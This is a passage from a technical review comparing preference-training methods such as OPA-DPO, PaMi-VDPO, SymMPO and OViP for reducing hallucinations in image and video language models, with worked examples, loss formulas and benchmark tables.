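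Yang and colleagues define "on-policy" with a fixed probability threshold, which has a related problem. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. With a typical token probability of 0.63, a 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-20}$, even if the model has just written it. A fixed threshold would therefore label most long descriptions off-policy. The average log-probability per token, which they use in their experiments, is a better measure.

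Their other argument concerns the update weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls from 0.5 as the margin grows. The margin depends on how many times more likely the preferred answer has become, regardless of how likely it is now. The table shows two answers with $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected answer's probability held constant.

| Preferred answer | Probability before | Probability after | Margin | Update weight |
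|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely correction | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| Answer the model sometimes gives | 1% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The correction is now ten billion times more likely, and the updates have lost most of their strength, yet the model would still almost never produce it. The other answer now appears in one response out of ten, and training on it continues at nearly full strength. Yang and colleagues write that the weight collapses after a single update. That seems too fast at their learning rate of one millionth, but the argument works just as well over many updates. It is more convincing than the argument from infinite divergence because it applies to a limited number of training steps.

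### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

OPA-DPO has four steps:

1. The original model answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V receives each image, the model's answer and a reference answer. It scores every sentence for accuracy from 1 to 4 and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model for two passes on the corrected answers and the reference answers.
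4. They run DPO for four passes, with the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model.

In one example, the model describes a man playing a video game in a living room with a potted plant, and GPT-4V changes the plant to a vase with flowers. GPT-4V's corrections are not always right, and Yang and colleagues found hallucinations in its feedback on this picture. The reference answers are the preferred answers from the RLAIF-V dataset, which are not human-written either.

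The fine-tuning in step 3 raises the probability of each token in the given answers. It uses no reference model, and the update for a token shrinks only as that token's probability approaches one. It can therefore keep making an unlikely correction more likely after DPO's updates would have become small.

In step 4, both the corrected answer and the reference answer are preferred to the model's original one. The loss also uses the image comparison and the probability penalty from *mDPO*, but the comparison image has 30% of its pixels masked instead of being cropped. The image comparison mattered for fluency as well as accuracy. Without it, the 7B model got stuck repeating words or sentences in 15.7% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

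The main experiment removes the fine-tuning step. For the 7B model with 4,800 examples, the AMBER hallucination rate (the percentage of image descriptions that mention at least one absent object) was 22.6% without fine-tuning and 11.6% with it. Coverage was almost the same (48.0% and 47.9%), so the difference does not come from naming fewer objects, although both runs had lower coverage than the original model. The next table adds hallucination rates for the original model and for fine-tuning alone.

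| Image test and model | Original | DPO only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, 7B | 34.7 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 11.6 |
| AMBER, 13B | 31.8 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Object HalBench, 7B | 55.7 | 23.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| Object HalBench, 13B | 51.0 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 16.3 |

The rate fell in every row, so DPO helped even without the fine-tuning step. The claim about unlikely corrections could still be true, because the model may have learned to avoid the rejected answers without becoming any more likely to write the preferred ones.

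If fine-tuning makes the corrections learnable for DPO, DPO should reduce errors more after fine-tuning than without it. The table gives mixed support for this. On AMBER with the 7B model, DPO lowered the rate by 12.1 points without fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it, so the effects of the two steps were roughly additive. With the 13B model, the reduction doubled from 4.3 to 8.6 points. On Object HalBench, DPO lowered the rate by fewer points after fine-tuning for both models, though there were fewer errors left to remove. Relative to the rate before DPO, the reduction was larger after fine-tuning in three of the four rows.

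Results from larger training sets provide some further support, since fine-tuning alone improved little as the number of examples grew, while the full method kept improving. However, Yang and colleagues do not report a useful control, which would be to fine-tune on other accurate answers that do not appear in the preference pairs and then run DPO. Without it, it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from making the corrections more likely and how much from starting DPO with a better model.

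They checked directly whether the corrections became more likely by computing the average log-probability per token, under each model, for 200 answers that GPT-4V had changed substantially. It hardly changed after DPO alone and rose considerably after the full method. This supports the claim that DPO struggles to raise the probability of corrections. The rise under the full method is much less surprising, since its fine-tuning step trains the model to write this kind of correction.

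The check also suggests that the update argument is incomplete. Making a 100-token answer ten billion times more likely would raise its average log-probability by 0.23 per token, and the corrections apparently gained much less than that. The margin can also grow because the rejected answers become less likely, as in likelihood displacement, and the updates would also fade in that case.

Most of the change in the 7B model happened during fine-tuning. On the same 200 answers, the average divergence per token from the original model was 0.039 after DPO alone, 0.276 after fine-tuning alone and 0.371 after both. DPO moved the model only 0.025 from its fine-tuned version. In effect, OPA-DPO adapts the model to the data during fine-tuning, which has no penalty for leaving the original model, and DPO then penalizes divergence only from the fine-tuned version.

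### On-policy but not online

OPA-DPO is on-policy in the sense that Yang and colleagues use, but it collects its answers, corrections and scores once, before any training, so it is not online. Unlike RLAIF-V, it is also not iterative.

The fine-tuning step creates a new mismatch. The original model wrote the rejected answers, but DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which already hallucinates less (23.2% on AMBER instead of 34.7%). Some of the rejected answers must therefore contain errors that this model no longer makes. The log-probability check covered only the corrected answers, so it does not show how likely the rejected ones still were. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) gives this kind of mismatch as the reason other researchers refresh their pairs in rounds. OViP samples new answers at every training step.

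OPA-DPO used fixed data but was competitive with RLAIF-V, which used 16,000 examples from four rounds. In the retests with LLaVA-1.5-7B, OPA-DPO had a lower hallucination rate on AMBER (11.6% against 16.2%) and Object HalBench (13.0% against 16.0%). RLAIF-V had a lower rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images (38% against 45%). The comparison provides little evidence about the value of new rounds, because OPA-DPO also used GPT-4V's corrections and a different loss.

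### Corrections in the model's own words

*Aligning with Your Own Voice*, an image study from 2026, avoids corrections the model would be unlikely to write by having it rewrite its own answers. LLaVA-1.5 first describes an image, and software extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the description. Two object detectors check the objects, and two Qwen3-VL models decide when the detectors disagree. The same two models check the attributes and relations. LLaVA then rewrites its answer to fix the errors and add missing details. The new version is checked again, and the researchers discard it if it still fails after several attempts. The final version becomes the preferred answer in ordinary DPO, and the original becomes the rejected one.

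The wording of the training data comes from the model, but the knowledge of what is wrong comes from the detectors and from Qwen3-VL models with 30 and 32 billion parameters. The paper's description of the data as coming from the model's intrinsic knowledge is therefore true only of the wording.

The researchers compared GPT-4V's corrections of 200 hallucinated descriptions with LLaVA-1.5-7B's own corrections. Under LLaVA-1.5-7B, GPT-4V's corrections were much less likely per token than the original answers, while the model's own were about as likely as the originals. The researchers then trained the model on 5,200 pairs of each kind.

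| Image test | Original model | GPT-4V's corrections | Model's own corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | 51.4% | 38.4% | 12.2% |
| AMBER, descriptions with an absent object | 32.5% | 31.7% | 12.6% |

This is close to a direct test of who should write the preferred answer. The difference is large, but part of it may come from how accurate the corrections are rather than who wrote them. The model's own corrections had to pass repeated checks, and the paper does not mention the same checks for GPT-4V's. On Object HalBench, 29.0% of GPT-4V's descriptions mention an object that is not in the image.

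GPT-4V's corrections barely helped on AMBER in the later study, while Yang and colleagues got from 34.7% to 22.6% with such corrections and no fine-tuning step. Yang's team asked GPT-4V for minimal changes, whereas the later corrections also added detail, which probably moved them further from the model's own style. The additional terms in the OPA-DPO loss may also have helped Yang's team. Outside corrections can evidently help somewhat if they stay close to the original answer.

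Using the model's own wording lowered some scores. The 7B model's coverage on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. The 13B model's score on MME, a test of general image understanding, fell from 1,528 to 1,364, and its score for reading text in images fell by almost half.

### Text models that learn more from outside answers

Experiments on text-only models show that a model's own answers are not always the better training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO, either on answers from an existing dataset or on answers sampled from the model itself. The same preference model labelled the answer pairs in both cases. The table gives length-corrected win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness.

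| Text model | Before training | Outside answers | Own answers | Own answers preferred to outside ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on outside answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |

Zephyr learned more from outside answers at first and more from its own later. Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the model rarely produces a good answer, so it learns little from comparing its own answers and needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, it gives reasonable answers, and high-quality pairs help more than varied ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than those in the dataset. At the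 start, the Llama-3 answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points, while the dataset raised it by 12.7. After one round on the dataset, the Llama-3 answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on the same data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers.

To choose between the two sources, Sun and colleagues have the preference model compare the model's own answers with outside answers to the same prompts. If the model's own answers win more than half of the comparisons, they recommend training on those. The last column of the table gives this share, defined as their algorithm implies (a caption in the paper defines it the other way round). The rule gives the right choice in every row of the table, but it failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers. The share was then 58%, which favoured a second round on Zephyr's own answers, but these raised the win rate by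 only 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for outside answers.

For image descriptions, the rule would probably favour GPT-4V's corrections, since a judge should usually prefer them to LLaVA's hallucinated originals. Yet LLaVA learned much more from its own corrections. One possible reason is that neither answer in the outside text pairs came from the model being trained. When GPT-4V's correction is paired with LLaVA's original, LLaVA can widen the margin just by learning to recognize GPT-4V's style.

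## PaMi-VDPO: making rejected videos during training

Ding and colleagues compare one correct answer under two videos, the original and an altered one, instead of comparing two answers. They call this basic method Video DPO (VDPO). The full method, PaMi-VDPO, uses several altered clips and weights them according to the prompt.

### One answer under two videos

VDPO starts from ordinary supervised training data, in which each example has a prompt $x$, a video $v_w$ and a correct answer $y$. At each training step, software alters the video to make a rejected clip $v_l$. Training then pushes the model to find the answer more likely under the original:

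$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v_l)}\right]\right)$$

For the clip of the cup, $y$ could be "The woman washes the cup and then pours coffee into it", and $v_l$ could be the same clip played backwards.

A preference for a certain style cannot lower this loss. Suppose training makes full sentences more likely whatever the video shows, and this adds 6 to the log-probability of the answer $y$. The increase is the same under the original and the reversed clip, so the margin stays at zero. To reach a margin of 1.8 with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of $y$ has to rise by 18 more under the original than under the reversed clip. The model can only do that by reacting to some difference between the two videos.

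It may not be the right difference, though. A model could learn that unnatural motion makes any answer less likely, which would widen the margin without the model checking whether the washing came first. The loss also allows likelihood displacement, in which the answer becomes less likely under both clips but falls further under the altered one. mDPO, an image method from Wang and colleagues that uses the same kind of comparison, has an extra term to prevent this, but VDPO does not. The omission could matter. When Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) removed such terms from a related image method in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, its average score on five tests fell from 63.35 to 61.15.

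### How similar the rejected clip should be

Ding and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 10,000 examples and compared several ways of altering a clip:

- cropping the frames
- taking another clip from the same long video
- shuffling or reversing the frames
- sampling the frames at a different rate
- taking a clip from an unrelated video

The model learned more from rejected clips that resembled the original. If the alternative to the cup video is a football match, the model can use almost any visual difference to widen the margin. In the experiments, the loss fell quickly with such clips and the model learned little. On VideoHallucer, using another clip from the same video raised the score by 3.5 points, and reversing the frames raised it by 1.0. In a later comparison with two rejected clips per example, using near-copies led to a gain of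 5.3 points, compared with 0.2 for dissimilar clips.

Results on images show the same pattern, up to a limit. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a small image model, with different kinds of rejected image and measured the share of its Object HalBench descriptions that mentioned an absent object. The share was 40.7% when the rejected image was a random other picture, 27.0% when it was a small random crop of the original, and 32.3% when it was made with a standard set of mild distortions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the mildly distorted images often matched the answer as well as the originals did.

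For video, the best alteration also depends on what the model should learn. In *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model as Ding's team, adding a VDPO-style comparison and a similar comparison between prompts to ordinary DPO. Their test rearranges the events in a video, and the model has to give the new order. A question counts as correct only if the model gets it right in at least three of four arrangements of the answer options. The model got 8.8% right before training, 16.6% after training with shuffled frames, 14.3% with some frames blanked out and 13.7% with crops. Shuffling had an advantage here because the test also changes the order of events.

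### When the rejected clip is not wrong

The closer a rejected clip is to the original, the greater the risk that the original answer is still correct for it. Suppose a video shows a red car overtaking a lorry. Reversing the video changes the answer to "Which vehicle is in front at the end?", but the answer to "What colour is the car?" is still "red", so the reversed clip is false-rejected for that question.

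The loss still trains the model to make "red" less likely given this clip than given the original. But both clips contain the same evidence about the colour, so the two log-ratios tend to rise and fall together and the margin stays near zero. The update weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ therefore stays near 0.5, while it shrinks for pairs that the model has already learned to tell apart. The model can lower the loss only by making its answer about colour depend on the direction of motion. This could explain why Ding and colleagues saw slower and more erratic training with near-copies. It could also explain why using another clip from the same video lowered the average on general video tests by 1.1 points, even though it helped most on VideoHallucer.

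The PaMi-VDPO paper tested the explanation by training one model on each of two sets of 3,000 questions, with shuffled frames as the rejected clips. For the first set, GPT-4o selected questions that depend on time, such as the direction of a movement or the order of events. The second set was a random sample of all kinds of questions. The model trained on time-related questions hallucinated less and kept its general performance, while the general performance of the model trained on mixed questions fell. Training was also more stable with the time-related questions, with a steadier loss.

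We would expect this if false-rejected clips cause the problem, because shuffling usually changes the answer to a question about time. However, the two sets also differ in subject. Questions about time might improve a video model under any training method, and one of the three general tests, TempCompass, is largely about time. Training on both sets without rejected clips would have separated the two explanations. Ding and colleagues also do not report how many clips in the mixed set were false-rejected.

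### How PaMi-VDPO weights the clips

Sorting questions with GPT-4o before training would be expensive, so PaMi-VDPO gives each example a set of candidate clips instead. By default there are two: another clip from the same long video (or a crop, if there is no other clip) and a shuffled copy. The idea is that whatever the prompt asks about, at least one of them should make the answer wrong. If $R(y \mid x, v)$ stands for the log-ratio in the VDPO loss, the new loss is

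$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PaMi}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[R(y \mid x, v_w) - \sum_i \alpha_i R(y \mid x, v_i)\right]\right)$$

where $v_i$ is a candidate clip and $\alpha_i$ its weight.

The weights depend on how much each alteration changes the model's output. Let $p$ be the output probabilities with the original video and $q_i$ those with candidate $i$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of them with their average, $m_i = \frac{1}{2}(p + q_i)$, and a softmax turns the resulting distances into weights that sum to one:

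$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q_i \,\|\, m_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}$$

The distance is zero if the two outputs are identical. Because the output depends on the prompt, the same shuffled clip can have a small distance for a question about colour and a larger one for a question about order. When Ding and colleagues measured the distance between visual features, which don't depend on the prompt, the gain on VideoHallucer fell from 5.3 points to 3.7.

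Suppose the shuffled clip has a distance of 0.1 and the other clip a distance of 0.5. Then $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.649$, so the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. With natural logarithms, the distance cannot exceed $\log 2$, so its exponential cannot exceed 2. With two candidates, even an exact copy of the original would therefore keep at least a third of the weight. The formula only reweights the clips, although Ding and colleagues describe this step as selecting the most different one.

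In practice, the weights will often be closer to equal than that. Suppose the model gives "washes first" a probability of 90% with the original video and 20% with the shuffled one, with the remaining probability on "pours first". That is nearly a complete reversal, yet the distance is only about 0.28. Against a candidate with a distance of zero, the shuffled clip would get a weight of 0.57. Dividing the distances by a small constant before the softmax, which the published formula does not do, would give the candidate with the larger distance much more of the weight. With a constant of 0.1, the weights of 0.40 and 0.60 in the earlier example would become 0.02 and 0.98.

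The method also cannot skip an example, because the weights of the shuffled copy and the other clip add up to one even if both are false-rejected. This may happen when the question is about the colour of a car that stays in view throughout.

The distance also has the weakness that it measures whether the model reacts to an alteration, not whether the alteration makes the answer wrong. Liang and colleagues found that after they rearranged the events, LLaVA-OneVision still gave the original order for 72.2% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Such clips are valid rejected videos, but their distance could be small, and PaMi-VDPO would then give less weight to the clips from which the model has most to learn. Liang's test doesn't correspond exactly to the distance, because it records only the chosen option, while the distance uses all the probabilities. The minimum weight of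 a third for every clip helps in these cases.

For images, Deng and colleagues dealt with false rejection before training. A vision model reads the prompt and the answer and plans a small edit that contradicts the answer. An image editor makes the edit, and the vision model checks the result. The edited image is close to the original, but the answer should be wrong for it. On LLaVA-OneVision, replacing AI-generated images with these edits raised the average image score of five earlier training methods by 0.25 to 1.23 points. The same approach could work for video, but it would lose PaMi-VDPO's main practical advantage, that shuffling frames takes almost no compute.

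### Results on video tests

Ding and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision in four ways on the same 10,000 examples. DPO needed pairs of answers, so they had the base model answer each prompt when given altered clips. GPT-4o scored these answers from 1 to 5 against the dataset's answer. Answers that scored above 4 became the preferred ones and those below 3 the rejected ones. The table shows the results in percent. The general average covers NExT-QA, Video-MME and TempCompass, which test video understanding.

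| Training | VideoHallucer, basic questions | VideoHallucer, hallucination questions | VideoHallucer, both right | EventHallusion, average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.1 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| Supervised | 85.1 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 68.0 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 67.6 |
| VDPO | 75.5 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 82.8 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

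VDPO with a single rejected clip was no better than DPO. It gained 7.1 points on hallucination questions but lost 8.6 on basic ones, so it seems to have partly learned to say "no" more often. PaMi-VDPO gained 9.1 points and lost only 1.3, which is much better evidence that the model distinguishes true from false claims. Supervised training on the same examples gained about 1.6 points overall, so the data alone could account for that much of PaMi-VDPO's 5.3-point overall gain.

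PaMi-VDPO was also the only method that improved descriptions on EventHallusion. It raised the share judged correct from 33.2% to 38.5%, or about 16 more of the 302 descriptions, while each of the other methods lowered it slightly. For a video of a man asleep on a gym floor, the DPO model described a stretching routine, while the PaMi-VDPO model described a person lying down and resting. DPO did better than PaMi-VDPO on the yes-or-no questions, with 69.9% against 67.9%.

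Ding and colleagues write that both DPO and VDPO suffer "notable drops" on the general tests. Their table supports this only for VDPO, whose average fell by 1.1 points. DPO gained 0.6 points over the base model but scored 0.4 points lower than supervised training, which may be the comparison they meant.

PaMi-VDPO tested the weighting by keeping the two candidate clips and changing only the formula for the weights. The next table shows the change from the base model, in points.

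| Weighting of the two clips | VideoHallucer, both right | General average |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on the clip with the larger distance | +5.3 | +1.2 |
| Equal weights | +4.6 | +0.4 |
| More weight on the clip with the smaller distance | +3.8 | −0.7 |

The results follow the order the theory predicts, but the differences are small. Equal weights give most of the gain, and even the wrong weighting beats VDPO with one clip, which gained 2.6 points. Most of the improvement over VDPO therefore seems to come from using two kinds of alteration. Weighting by distance adds 0.7 points over equal weights, and Ding and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much such scores vary by chance.

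Adding more clips made little difference, as the VideoHallucer score with four candidates was 54.1%. The kind of alteration mattered somewhat more. Scores ranged from 52.6% to 53.8% across six combinations of one visual and one temporal change. The researchers chose the best combination on the same tests that they report, which slightly inflates the main result, although even the weakest combination beat DPO.

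### Which parts are online

Since the answers are fixed, only the clips and their weights could make PaMi-VDPO online. Shuffling and cropping do not depend on the model, so the clips could be prepared in advance. Only the weights change as the model learns, and with two candidates each weight must stay between one third and two thirds.

This limits how far training can adapt to new mistakes. Suppose the model starts to claim that the woman dries the cup. PaMi-VDPO never samples that answer, so no training pair marks it as rejected. The claim will become less likely only if the model learns to rely more on the video in general. PaMi-VDPO avoids outdated rejected answers only because it uses no rejected answers.

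The dataset's errors also remain. Ding and colleagues stress that the method needs no GPT-4 or human supervision, which is correct for making the pairs, but a person or a model still had to write the answers first. One of the two sources, LLaVA-Video-178K, is described by its creators as synthetic data. If one of its answers gets the order of events wrong, PaMi-VDPO will train the model to link that answer to the original video and will treat a reversed clip that fits the answer better as rejected.

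### The normalizing term

The other objection concerns the part of DPO's reward that depends only on the prompt and the picture. Written out in full, the reward is

$$r(x, v, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)} + \beta \log Z(x, v), \qquad Z(x, v) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)\, e^{r(x, v, y)/\beta}$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate $Z$ directly. In ordinary DPO the two $Z$ terms cancel, but in VDPO the videos differ. If $u$ is the margin in the VDPO loss, the derivation calls for $u + c$, where

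$$c = \beta \log Z(x, v_w) - \beta \log Z(x, v_l)$$

VDPO leaves $c$ out. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to image methods such as mDPO, and it applies to VDPO in the same way.

They also show that omitting $c$ does not change the direction of the update for any one pair, because $c$ does not depend on the model's parameters. It does change the update's strength, from $\sigma(-(u+c))$ to $\sigma(-u)$. At the start of training, when $u$ is zero, VDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while the full formula would give 0.27 to a pair with $c = 1$ and 0.73 to a pair with $c = -1$. VDPO may therefore give some pairs too much weight and others too little.

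The objection does not rule out the VDPO loss, because the reward can also be defined as $\beta$ times the log-ratio alone. Each term in the sum for $Z$ then reduces to $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)$, so the sum is 1 for every video and $c$ disappears. This definition assumes that no video earns higher rewards than another across all answers. Under that assumption, the VDPO loss is still a coherent way to contrast two videos, but it does not follow from DPO's original derivation, which allows any reward. Experiments would have to show whether the assumption reduces accuracy.

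The remedy of Liu and colleagues, called SymMPO, is to give the altered image a correct answer of its own. If $y$ is the answer for the original image $m$, and $y'$ the answer for the similar image $m'$, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[R(y \mid x, m) - R(y' \mid x, m)\right]\right) - \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[R(y' \mid x, m') - R(y \mid x, m')\right]\right)$$

Each bracket compares two answers given the same image, so the normalizing terms cancel. The full loss also includes ordinary DPO, a penalty for unequal margins in the two brackets, and a term that keeps the probability of the correct answers from falling.

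In the cup example, the model would have to prefer "washes, then pours" for the original clip and "pours, then washes" for the reversed one. Preferring either answer for its style would help with one clip and hurt with the other. The same design could also handle false-rejected clips. If the question is about the colour of the car and both answers are "red", the two log-ratios in each bracket are identical, so the pair causes no update. However, each altered clip needs a correct answer, which takes more work than shuffling frames. For their photographs, Liu and colleagues paired each image with its nearest neighbour in the dataset, then produced the answers using captions from one large model and rewriting by another.

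They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same data with three methods. The table shows the results on image tests as percentages. HallusionBench contains questions about misleading or illusory pictures.

| Image test | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, accuracy (higher is better) | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| AMBER yes-or-no questions, accuracy (higher is better) | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
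| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object (lower is better) | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

SymMPO beats mDPO on all four tests, though the difference on MMHal-Bench comes from only 7 of 96 answers. Both do clearly worse than plain DPO on Object HalBench, the only one of the four that counts invented objects in full descriptions. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to captions that miss fine detail, but that explanation is not convincing because DPO's answer pairs came from the same captions.

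SymMPO also differs from mDPO in its answers and its extra terms, so these results do not isolate the normalizing term. The advantage disappeared when Deng and colleagues compared the two methods again, using a version of SymMPO without one of its terms to keep the amount of labelled data equal. They tested two base models, including LLaVA-OneVision, with two sets of altered images. In these four comparisons, the average scores on five image tests differed by at most 0.18 points, and each method was ahead in two.

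Deng and colleagues also tried to measure how much the mismatch lowers performance. When the altered images were AI-generated, comparing one answer under two images gave an average score 1.97 points lower than comparing two answers under one image. When the altered images were edited near-copies, the gap was 0.56 points. Some of the difference in both cases may not come from the normalizing term, because the two losses learn from different comparisons. Still, the term should matter less when the images are alike, since similar inputs should have similar values of $Z$. If so, favoring near-copies also limits the error in PaMi-VDPO's loss, but nobody has measured this for video.

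The terms also cancel if both images are put into the same input. Deng and colleagues do this and add an instruction such as "respond based on the first image", so the loss can compare two answers under identical conditions. This method had the highest average in all four comparisons, beating the best alternative by 0.26 to 1.24 points. A video version would have to process twice as many frames at once.

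Despite this objection, *PEA-DPO* (August 2026), an image method, still compares one answer under two images. A modified version of its loss drops the reference model and requires the answer's average log-probability per token to differ between the two images by a fixed target amount. That version no longer uses DPO's reward formula, so it has no $Z$ to cancel.

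## OViP: training on mistakes sampled as the model learns

PaMi-VDPO never samples answers from the model, so its training cannot directly target new mistakes. OViP, an image method, can because it samples answers at every training step. Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SymMPO) also ran the same training on answers sampled beforehand, which directly tests whether the timing matters.

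### One question through the loop

OViP's opening example is a picture with no bats in it. Given "There are" as the start of an answer, the untrained model assigned a probability of 70.9% to "two" as the next word and 2.5% to "no".

Suppose the question is how many bats there are, the reference answer is "There are no bats", and every answer begins with "There are". One turn of the loop then goes as follows:

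1. The current model writes 16 answers. About 11 of them say "two", and the chance that at least one says "no" is about one in three.
2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it a score from 0 to 10.
3. A filter forms pairs of good and bad answers.
4. For each pair, the same text model describes an image to fit the bad answer, and an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, draws it.
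5. The pair goes into a buffer together with the original and the generated image. Once the buffer holds 16 such sets, the model trains on 16 of them.

The filter accepts a pair if the preferred answer scores at least 6, the rejected one scores at most 4, and the gap is larger than both 3 and twice the standard deviation of the 16 scores. If one answer says "no" and scores 9 while the other fifteen score 1, the standard deviation is 1.9. The gap of 8 exceeds the required 3.9, so the "no" can be paired with any of the other answers. Each answer can go into only one pair, so this question yields only one pair.

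If none of the 16 answers is good, OViP uses the reference answer as the preferred answer and pairs it with the lowest-scoring sample. In the bats example, this would happen about two-thirds of the time at the start of training. The preferred answer then comes from outside the model, as in OPA-DPO, and the model may be unlikely to write it. Liu and colleagues do not report how often OViP uses the reference answer.

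The paper's pseudocode also applies the fallback more widely than its text suggests, using it whenever no pair passes the filter and at least one answer scores below 5. Suppose the model has improved, and eight answers score 9 while eight score 1. The standard deviation is 4, and the gap of 8 is not larger than twice that, so the reference answer replaces eight good answers from the model. Real scores will rarely split so neatly, but the filter is generally strictest when good and bad answers are about equally common.

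Once all 16 answers are right, the question produces no pair and the loop moves on. With a fixed dataset, the model would keep training on the bats.

The buffer is needed because some questions yield several pairs and others none. The loop samples until it has enough pairs for a batch and saves any extras, so a batch may include answers from a version of the model that is a few updates old.

After offline training, the probability of "two" was 42.7% and of "no" 39.5%, so the model was still slightly more likely to invent two bats than to say there were none. After online training, the probabilities were 7.1% for "two" and 88.2% for "no". The researchers chose this one example for their opening figure, so it illustrates the effect but is weak evidence of its typical size.

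### An index that depends on its reference

Most of the comparisons in *OViP* use a combined score, the Hallucination Reduction Index. It draws on five image tests: descriptions on AMBER and Object HalBench, yes-or-no questions on AMBER, MMHal-Bench, and LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, a set of 60 open-ended questions. For the descriptions it uses an F1 score that also takes coverage into account, so a model cannot do well just by saying less. The formula is

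$$\text{HRI} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} 2\,\frac{s_k - b_k}{t_k - b_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the trained model's score on test $k$, $b_k$ the untrained model's score and $t_k$ a reference score. The untrained model gets 0, and a model that matches the reference on every test gets 10. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the reference is OViP itself after two passes through the data, so its score of 10 is true by definition.

This choice matters because if the reference improved only a little on a test, the formula divides by a small number and gives that test a lot of weight. The table shows the results, calculated from the published scores, when OViP after one pass is the reference instead.

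| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tests | Reference: OViP, two passes (as published) | Reference: OViP, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| HALVA | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| OViP, one pass | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| OViP, two passes | 10.0 | 11.5 |

HALVA, an offline method, moves from last to first even though the models' answers don't change, because its 3.61-point gain on Object HalBench counts for much more when the formula divides it by 1.10 instead of 1.78.

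The reference also changes between experiments. To compare loss functions, Liu and colleagues used the best score on each test as the reference, which would lower OViP's one-pass result from 9.6 to 7.6. For the 13B model, they set the Object HalBench reference by hand at 79.0, because almost no method had improved on that test. Index values therefore cannot be compared across experiments or between the 7B and 13B models, so they cannot support Liu and colleagues' claim that OViP's gains grow with model size.

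### Sampling before or during training

After training on the same source data, the 7B model scored 1.7 with DPO, 3.0 with mDPO and 9.6 with OViP. This comparison mixes two changes, because DPO and mDPO used the answers already in the dataset, whereas OViP used the model's own.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only when they sampled answers from the model and filtered them. They did this before training in the offline runs and during training in the online runs. Both kinds of run lasted one pass, and the online runs scored at least 4 points higher on the index, whether they used the plain DPO loss or the full OViP loss.

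Liu and colleagues report that online training also did better on each of the five tests. If so, the direction of the result does not depend on the reference, although the size of the 4-point gap does. Spread evenly over the tests, the 4 points would be 0.8 points of F1 on AMBER descriptions, 0.3 points on MMHal-Bench and 1.5 points on LLaVA-Bench. LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions, so a 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The agreement across five tests and two losses is better evidence for online training than the size of the gap.

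It is less clear why timing helps. Fresh answers match the model's current mistakes, but the online loop also drops questions the model has mastered, so some of the benefit might come from a better choice of questions. One could test this by training on fixed pairs and regularly dropping those whose mistake the model no longer makes. This would still require some sampling to check for the mistakes, but no new training answers.

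GRPO, which uses no generated images, gives some further evidence. After two passes, it scored 6.8 on the 7B model and 5.0 on the 13B model, compared with 10.0 and 8.0 for OViP. GRPO did much better than offline DPO on both models, though it used a different loss and twice as many passes.

### What happens in a second pass

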